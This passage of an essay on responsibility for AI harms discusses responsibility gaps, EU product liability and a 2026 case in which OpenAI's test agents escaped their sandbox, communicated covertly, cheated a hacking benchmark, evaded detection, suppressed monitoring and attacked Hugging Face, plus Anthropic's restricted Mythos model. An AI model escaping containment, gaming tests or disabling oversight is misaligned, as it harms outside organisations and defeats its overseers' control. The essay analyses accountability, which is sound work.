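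Matthias anticipated the appeal to statistics and rejected it in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But responsibility doesn't require certainty about the outcome. We blame a drunk driver for taking the risk, even though he doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. Matthias's own cancer example also depends on rates, since he praises the programmer for choosing to make false alarms more likely and missed cancers less likely.

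Lawyers who submit court documents containing invented citations have made a similar excuse. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that the way language models work makes such fabrications "a foreseeable engineering risk", so lawyers cannot claim to be surprised. They have reason to check every citation, even if they don't know which ones are false.

Knowing the total does not by itself make the developer blameworthy. A car manufacturer knows that some of its customers will die on the road, but we don't usually blame it for selling cars. Blame depends on whether the risk was justified and whether the developer could reasonably have reduced it. The developer could put suspicious messages in a folder instead of deleting them, remind users to check the folder, or let clinics register their addresses.

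Suppose the developer could instead have chosen a setting that let through slightly more spam but blocked only 0.01% of legitimate messages. That setting would have avoided 9,000 of the 10,000 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it would have let through the child's test result. It seems fair to blame the developer for the death as well as for the poor setting.

If the best alternative would have blocked 0.08%, the developer still lost 2,000 messages unnecessarily, but there is only a 20% chance that the child's result was one of them. If a court asked each family to prove that the better setting would probably have saved its message, it would reject every claim. The developer would be to blame for the risk it imposed on everyone, even though nobody could show that it was responsible for any particular loss.

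If no better setting existed and the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, it would not be blameworthy at all, even though it had predicted the total number of mistakes almost exactly. Its excuse would be the care it took, not the unpredictability of the network.

Søgaard and Stamatiou suggest managing risk instead of assigning moral responsibility. They call someone "p-responsible" for an event if restraining that person is the most effective way to prevent it. For example, a school shooter with a brain tumour may not be morally responsible, but the police should stop him anyway. A regulator could test filters before they go on sale, withdraw dangerous ones, and restrain a developer that was likely to release more. However, Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that this would give a reason to hold one developer more accountable than another, since even a well-meaning developer might draw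 unlucky starting values. Measured error rates would provide a reason, because a developer whose filter loses ten times as many medical messages as another's has more to explain.

### Whether anything is missing

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She can't predict what it will do, but if it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame for her negligence. So a responsibility gap can exist only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then asks what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but could be excused by a machine's autonomy. He thinks nobody has given a clear answer.

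Søgaard and Stamatiou reply that negligence depends on foreseeability, which their five facts rule out. The arithmetic above supports Königs, because a developer can be negligent about an error rate without foreseeing any single error. He doesn't deny that gaps exist, but he thinks they would not be very worrying. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap already means that something is missing that ought to be there.

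If the developer, the clinic and the parent all took reasonable care, it isn't obvious that there is a gap in responsibility. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, he says, society bears the cost. The lost test result may be another such accident, although the family's loss is far worse than a space agency's.

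Tigard (2020) goes further than Königs and denies that technology creates a gap at all. He points out that people often can't give adequate reasons for their own decisions either, for example because of unconscious biases, but we still ask them to answer for those decisions. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, he says that we often hold people to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past". That is a good reason to question the filter's developer, which can change the filter, but a weaker reason to blame it, since blame can be useful even when it is undeserved.

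### Answering for harm without being at fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that this was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) thinks the driver is morally answerable for the death, even though he isn't to blame for it. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The driver owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

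Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do what you had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today, as promised, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing is to answer to the family.

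The filter's developer meets both of Kiener's conditions because it contributed to the child's death and had an obligation to guard against losing important messages. The parents can therefore ask how it chose the filter's settings, what it knew about medical emails and what it will change. Unlike strict liability, this duty requires the developer to explain itself rather than pay. It can avoid blame by showing that it took care, but it still has to answer the parents' questions.

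Many other people may be answerable too, including engineers, testers, regulators and users. One person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. But it is impractical to question everybody and unfair to pick out a few. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* offers a way to manage this by attaching different duties to different roles. The company that supplies a system must make it possible for people to oversee it, and the organisation that uses it must appoint somebody competent to do so. The parents could then ask each about its own duty.

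A critic might object that this doesn't address the gap, which was supposed to be an absence of blame. Kiener answers that it is unclear what blame would add once everyone involved has properly answered for the harm. If their answers reveal that someone was at fault, blame can follow. This is a good reply when the developers were careful, because the parents would have learned what happened and there would be no fault to condemn.

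Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, holds everyone causally involved fully responsible by default. He uses two Dutch cases to show when to apply this default and when to override it. Dutch law let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court held all three riders responsible when a third joined a pair, because any of them could easily have put things right. But in 1931 the court had held only the fourth boat responsible when it moored alongside three others and broke a similar limit, because the others could not easily move.

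By this test, the filter's developer has a large share of the responsibility, since it can change the settings for everyone. The parent could have checked the spam folder, but only if there was one and they were expecting a message. Floridi admits that his default can be unfair to people who could not have prevented a harm, but replies that some situations are tragic and that the purpose is to prevent harm rather than to punish. If everyone knows the rule in advance, they have a reason to watch one another. He also accepts that the rule might make people too cautious and discourage innovation.

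*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives an example that is hard for Floridi's view to handle. A toolmaker builds an automated hacking tool with the best safeguards available. Later, a user replaces its language model with a more powerful one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. Blaming the toolmaker would be the backdated accountability that the paper warns against.

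The objection doesn't excuse a developer that knew its system's error rate at the time of release. It would excuse the filter's developer if, for example, the clinic changed the format of its emails in a way nobody could have expected and the filter began to block them. But once the developer heard about the first lost result, it would know about the problem, and a second death would be much harder to excuse.

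### Strict liability and what science could have found

The usual justification for strict liability resembles the argument that whoever profits from a network's successes should bear the cost of its failures. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems and covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must show only that the product was defective and caused the harm.

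Under the directive, a manufacturer of a learning machine can't rely on Matthias's argument. Courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning when they decide whether it is defective. Manufacturers normally have a defence if a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if software or updates under their control caused it.

Even under strict liability, a developer is liable only if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Nobody is entitled to expect a spam filter that never makes a mistake. The child's family might have to argue that this filter lost too many medical messages, or that it deleted them without notifying anyone. That would bring back many of the questions about reasonable precautions that strict liability is meant to avoid.

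Outsiders also find it hard to prove that a neural network is defective. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) recommends a similar presumption, which the developer could try to rebut, whenever a system causes a foreseeable category of harm. Lost messages are a foreseeable harm of a spam filter, so the presumption would apply to them.

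The directive keeps one defence that depends on knowledge. A manufacturer is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The standard is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew or what its competitors usually did. A developer that had used a weak test in good faith could not use the defence if a published method would have found the defect. American courts have taken a similar approach in some cases. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes one decision under which a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal".

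*Operational Agency* would go further and treat developers as knowing about any risk reflected in their training data. This seems excessive for a large language model, whose training data may mention almost every danger people have written about. Developers can't investigate them all, and a rule that treats every harm as foreseeable doesn't help them decide which to investigate first.

Courts applying the EU's previous directive, from 1985, had to decide whether the defence covers a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular item. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. It held that the defence applies only to unknown dangers. Manufacturers knew that bottles could have such cracks, so it made no difference that they couldn't find every one. In 2001 the High Court in England reached a similar conclusion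 in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no test to show which.

If courts read the new directive in the same way, the filter's developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody could predict which messages the filter would block, because the developer knew it would block some. It could still use that defence for a kind of failure that nobody had yet discovered.

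Some countries may not excuse even that failure. The 1985 directive let member states abolish the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products. Spain abolished it for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets states keep such rules, but they can introduce new ones only for specific categories of product, and only if the measure is proportionate and justified by the public interest. A developer whose AI system has an undiscoverable defect could therefore owe compensation in one member state and nothing in another for the same conduct, with the same knowledge.

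## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The spam filter's developer knew how often its product would go wrong but not which messages it would block. A company that builds AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) may likewise know how much damage its agents could do without knowing whether they will do it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, but some of its staff had seen agents misbehave weeks earlier. California is now suing the company, arguing in part that the attack was foreseeable.

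### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's fullest account, explains that the test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off other safeguards that its products have, to find the most the models could do.

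The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the result of six days' work at the company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

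The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected nothing else its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also copied some of Hugging Face's private code and got into part of OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI first thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. The independent investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, and had attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could avoid detection. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for that kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

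### Who knew what, and when

On 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried it out. Several of its staff had seen signs earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which pieces together a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures.

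| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents leave messages and reach the internet without permission | One team sees both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service | The security team repairs the service and testing resumes, but the leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
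| 8 to 13 July | Agents rebuild the board, get back online and attack Hugging Face | Nobody notices |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 to 21 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's network | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

Some of these signs are more damaging than others. In the first message OpenAI has found, from 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had seen a missing file. A team that found such notes might reasonably have treated them as a curiosity. The internet access was more serious, because the test environment was partly meant to prevent it.

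The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. People investigated the alert, correctly identified its cause and let the test continue. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post omits the alert, although the technical report OpenAI published the same day includes it.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues make the decision look worse than the evidence supports. They cite 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for 27 June, but those figures come from an investigation that covered 7 to 13 July. The on-call staff may have seen far fewer messages on the board.

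OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. This resembles the situation at Boeing, where one group of employees knew something that another group needed. But the responders at OpenAI had made their discovery only days earlier, while investigating an alert about the same service. Before restarting the tests, the leaders could have asked whether anyone had already seen agents misusing that service. They also knew that agents had obtained access they should not have had, because the repairs included revoking it.

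OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company also had software that scans this reasoning for misbehaviour. It ran the software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That system may benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI has been improving its monitoring in response to the attack. However, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the August report, argues that even the monitoring OpenAI routinely applied to its products would have caught the agents.

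### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) first described its part in the attack in a statement on 21 July, which it called preliminary. It said that the test environment was "highly isolated" and that its own security team had discovered the activity. The second claim was true of the alert on 19 July. But the statement did not mention that staff had seen agents on the internet in May, or that OpenAI had restarted the tests after a security incident two weeks earlier. Leaving these events out was misleading only if the writers knew about them, and a day after the discovery they may not have.

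A week later, OpenAI added that its review had found a small number of other cases in which agents had used people's accounts on outside services. It also said it had deactivated the internal model. But Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues report that OpenAI found a last copy of a research model still running on 29 July. If this was the same model, OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated the model was wrong when published, though OpenAI may have believed it.

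OpenAI described the early signs differently in its two documents of 26 August. It wrote in the technical report, as Axios and Forlini quote it, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". With "could", OpenAI concedes that it was able to respond sooner, and with "should" it seems to concede that it ought to have. On the capacity view of blame, a developer is blameworthy only if both are true. But both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which weakens the concession. Hindsight is a fair excuse for overlooking a strange message in May, but a poor one for 27 June, when the staff had the facts.

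The largest discrepancy emerged in the autumn. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

California also says that OpenAI refused to give details, so it is hard to know how bad these incidents were. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have. OpenAI may also have discovered many of them after July, when it went back through old records. Incidents found that way do not show what anyone knew before the attack, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it published so few.

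### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the lawsuit on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that the state still has to prove.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims OpenAI knew that the models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and attack them without help, and that they behaved unpredictably, sometimes resorting to deception or destruction to finish a task. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

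The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests that its safeguards could not contain. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

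Unlike Boeing, which understated what its software could do, OpenAI had said openly that models like GPT-5.6 Sol were good at hacking. California accuses the company of exaggerating how well it controlled them. The effect on outsiders is similar, because people who trust the controls have less reason to prepare for an attack.

California's complaint and OpenAI's published accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's admission, it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has said that an alert in its own network led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

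California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, give up any profits from them, return any money it obtained improperly and pay $2,500 for each violation. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

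A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states are also investigating, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues. A coalition of attorneys general thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a broader case, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November to stop them from developing AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks.

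### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said that the company took misalignment seriously and had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI listed what it had done since July, including publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying the organisations affected and strengthening its safeguards.

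The statement does not discuss whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's August account contains material for a fuller defence. That defence begins with the purpose of the test, which was to find out how dangerous the models were so that OpenAI could choose suitable safeguards before releasing any. If OpenAI had left the refusals on, the test would have understated the models' abilities, and the company would have been open to the same criticism as Meta.

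This is a good reason for removing refusals, but it does not explain the lack of monitoring. Software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not make the agent worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have monitored its models while measuring their full capabilities.

OpenAI can also say that it took precautions. It had tested the environment, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and after the July outage it made repairs before restarting the tests. However, OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit flaws, and a model that did this well was more likely to find a flaw in the environment itself. OpenAI therefore could not rely on the environment merely because nobody had yet found a flaw in it.

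OpenAI's products were much safer than the models in the test. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI knew how to make the behaviour rarer, at least for the public, but it also helps to explain why its staff were not more worried. People who mostly see the models with these safeguards may underestimate what the same models will do without them.

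After the attack, OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, gave outside investigators about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now expects staff who receive the most severe kind of alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue, and staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is close to Guerrero's view that people in doubt about a serious harm should hold back.

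These repairs do not make the earlier decisions less blameworthy, but they count towards accountability because OpenAI owed Hugging Face and the public an explanation and some assurance about the future. If California is right that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited messages, the company has only partly met that duty.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures make it unfair to treat OpenAI as uniquely reckless, though they may show that the whole industry, including OpenAI, was careless. Because they came after July, they can't show that OpenAI should have expected the attack.

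### What the models could do and what they would do

OpenAI could plead that it did not know its models were able to carry out such an attack, or that it did not know they would. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that nobody should have been surprised by the models' ability, and treats their choice to use it as a separate matter.

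Epoch AI relies mostly on outside tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task the institute thought would take human experts several working days. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos also scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability.

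Epoch AI published its analysis after the attack, when it was easy to pick out the results that pointed towards an attack. Epoch AI admits that the exact details would have been hard to predict. The results also did not cover the internal model that did most of the damage. But in July OpenAI described that model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had no reason to think it was less dangerous.

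OpenAI's own conduct is stronger evidence. It assesses dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and before the attack it had already limited full access to its models' hacking abilities to approved users. A company does not usually restrict an ability that it thinks its product lacks, so OpenAI can't plausibly claim that it didn't know what its models could do. Its statement in August that its next class of models, Astra, might have "cyber-critical capabilities" came too late to show what it believed before the attack.

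OpenAI can more plausibly claim that it did not know what its agents would do. Cheating on a test is very different from attacking another company, and some agents refused to take part. One of the three independent investigators called the attack "absolutely wild" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If a specialist was surprised, OpenAI's staff may have been too, although they had records that outsiders had not seen.

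Those records showed that while OpenAI was training the internal model, its agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent one another unauthorised messages. In some cases training rewarded them for getting round a restriction. OpenAI says it found these patterns when it looked back after the attack, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that they were "not that hidden". The company also knew of problems with another internal model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, OpenAI disclosed those problems the day before its first statement on the attack.

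An incident at the AI Security Institute was an even closer parallel. The institute had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the systems running the test. Epoch AI lists the incident with the evidence about capability, but it is stronger evidence about propensity. OpenAI's agents were in much the same position as that model. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

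So OpenAI probably could have known that its agents might go outside the test, even if it didn't. A developer that already knows a capability is dangerous also needs to know less about whether its system is inclined to use it. A zookeeper doesn't have to find out whether a particular tiger wants to attack visitors before locking its cage. OpenAI did try to contain its agents, which suggests it had considered that they might escape. It is most open to blame for carrying on after it learned that the containment had weaknesses.

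### How closely a developer must foresee the harm

Nobody at OpenAI foresaw that its agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test's scoring worked. Whether this excuses the company depends on how closely a foreseen harm must match the actual harm for someone to be responsible for it.

Michael Zimmerman, whose regress argument would excuse most people who act in ignorance, requires a close match. So does Manuel Vargas, who illustrates the difficulty with a teenager called Jeff. Jeff notices that jerks are popular and decides to become one, and he succeeds so well that rudeness becomes a habit. Years later, as a manager, he is needlessly cruel when laying off some employees and doesn't notice. If he is to blame, it seems to be because of his decision as a teenager, but he could hardly have foreseen then that he would lay those people off. Vargas concludes that tracing blame back to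 an earlier choice often fails to explain why we hold people responsible.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk, which most teenagers could work out. He did not have to foresee the layoffs.

In OpenAI's case, the earlier choice was to restart the tests on 7 July. Whether the company is to blame for what followed depends on how one describes the harm.

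| What OpenAI had to foresee | Could it have done so by 7 July? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents will attack Hugging Face to learn how a test's scoring works | No | OpenAI is not to blame for the attack |
| Agents will break into some outside organisation's systems | Probably, if its staff had shared what they knew | OpenAI is to blame if it failed to take reasonable precautions |
| AI will contribute to cyberattacks | Yes, and California says it had warned of this for nearly a decade | Every developer of such models has foreseen the harm |

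Zimmerman and Vargas's requirement leads to the first row, and Fischer and Tognazzini's leads to the second. The first has the awkward result that the more bizarre an AI system's behaviour is, the better the developer's excuse becomes. The agents' motive was so odd and pointless that no one could have predicted it. It would be strange if that made OpenAI less responsible than it would have been for an ordinary attack.

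But a description can be too general. If it were enough to foresee that AI would contribute to cyberattacks, a developer could be to blame for any attack involving its models, however carefully it had looked for specific dangers. Fischer and Tognazzini need some way to rule out descriptions as general as the one in the third row.

One way is to ask what a person who foresaw the harm would have done. Someone who expected agents to break into an unknown company's systems would have monitored the tests, cut off internet access more thoroughly or delayed the restart. Someone who knew that the target would be Hugging Face would have done the same, and might also have warned Hugging Face. Knowing the target makes little difference to the main precautions, so not knowing it is a poor excuse for failing to take them. By contrast, someone who expected only that AI would contribute to cyberattacks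 would have had no reason to monitor one test rather than another.

A defender of the narrow view could reply that the description also has to include how serious the harm would be, because people owe more precautions against serious harms than against minor ones. OpenAI's staff may have expected an agent to download a file without permission, not hundreds of agents to attack a company for more than two days. But a company that knows its agents can take over a simulated corporate network has reason to think that an escape could be serious.

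On the narrow view, OpenAI could still be to blame for carelessly restarting the tests and for the risk that created, but not for the attack on Hugging Face that followed.

### How lawyers choose the description

Each side in a lawsuit wants the description of the risk that helps it win, whereas philosophers look for the right one. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) predicts that people who sue over harm by AI agents will describe the risk in general terms, and that developers will point to the particular chain of events and call it too remote or novel. California and OpenAI have done roughly this. California says that anyone could expect trouble from dangerous models in a flawed environment, while OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented and stressed that the agents used unknown flaws.

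American courts treat foreseeability differently, which gives both sides room to argue. A few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider it when deciding whether a defendant in a negligence case owed a duty of care. Most still do, and they usually look at the plaintiff's particular injury or risk. Others ask whether the defendant's conduct created a class of risk that includes the injury. Only a handful consistently ask about the general range of harm. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same attack even if they agreed on the facts.

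Abungu proposes that courts use broad categories when deciding whether a developer owed a duty. They would treat it as foreseeable, for example, that autonomous agents might injure someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. A jury would consider the details later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. This would stop a developer from ending a case early by saying that its agents had behaved strangely, but it could still argue to the jury that their strange behavior made the harm too remote.

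The justification is that developers partly created the unpredictability. They choose designs that perform well over ones that people can understand, and they let agents work without supervision. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks it would be unfair to let developers benefit from them in court.

This argument is weaker for the models than for the tests. Perhaps nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose behaviour people can predict, in which case the only alternative is not to build it. But OpenAI could have made its tests more predictable, since it already owned software that could read the agents' reasoning. Its ignorance of what they were doing between 8 and 13 July resulted largely from its own choice.

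Abungu's proposal would not apply to California's case, because it covers negligence claims for personal injury and the agents injured nobody. California is suing over business practices and public nuisance, so the court may treat foreseeability differently. The same argument about descriptions could still arise, because Bonta's account of what OpenAI did wrong depends heavily on the claim that it should have foreseen the attack.

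### Calling the agents "rogue"

Many reports said the agents had gone rogue. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) used the phrase the day after OpenAI's first statement. "Rogue" normally describes someone who has broken free of the people in charge, so it directs attention to the agents. Bonta objects to the word as science fiction. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to "misaligned" and "autonomous" too, because they think such words present ordinary management failures as the independent acts of a machine. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk building the company's defence.

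They would start instead with the people who decided to loosen the rules, keep the test running in June and restart it in July. They also think it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The dismissals alone do not establish the company's motive. But if it fired them because of their warnings, it made others less likely to report problems, and any ignorance that resulted would be culpable.

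The independent investigation's narrow scope makes their worry about the framing reasonable. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, and the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its internal inquiry. They learned a great deal about the agents' motives but much less about the company's decisions. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in May and June, the period that matters most for blame.

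Still, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues go too far when they treat the agents' behaviour as simply the result of human decisions. No manager decided to attack Hugging Face, and the agents' records show that some of them noted the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. Engineers need to understand why that happened to prevent it. In OpenAI's measurements, the same kind of model behaved very differently under different instructions and safeguards, so a developer can study and change its propensities.

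Calling a model misaligned does not always help its developer either. If a man knows that his dog bites and lets it off the lead, the dog's bad temper makes him more blameworthy. In his complaint, Bonta rejects the talk of rogue AI, but he likewise alleges that OpenAI knew its models were deceptive and unpredictable, and argues that it should therefore have guarded against them. The bank experiment gives some evidence that the public reasons similarly, since participants still blamed the developer heavily when the system decided by itself to hack the bank.

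Calling the agents "rogue" is misleading mainly because it suggests that their behaviour came without warning. "Misaligned" does not suggest this, and a developer can learn that its agents are misaligned before they harm anyone. An investigator who calls the agents misaligned should also ask who at OpenAI had seen the misalignment by 7 July, and whether that person could have stopped the tests.

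## Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced as dangerous and held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic was open about the danger, whereas Boeing had kept quiet about what MCAS could do and Meta had published low scores that a better test would have raised. If a developer like Anthropic still deserves blame when its model contributes to harm, the reason can't be that it hid the danger.

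### From a leak to an announcement

The public first heard about the model by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One of them, a draft blog post, described a model called Claude Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

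The leaked draft already included a plan to give defenders early access, so Anthropic did not invent its caution afterward to limit the damage. But Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it is weaker evidence than Boeing's emails of what staff privately believed.

The official announcement came on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

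*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. In one, the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to work overnight on finding a way to run their own code on someone else's computer, and they had a complete exploit by morning.

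Access to this family of models changed several times during the year. The table combines dates from Anthropic's announcements, the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, and *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on AI policy.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, get Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws |
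| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a version of the new Mythos 5 with safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
| 26 to 30 June | The government lets trusted partners use both models again, then lifts its controls on Fable 5 |
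| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models |

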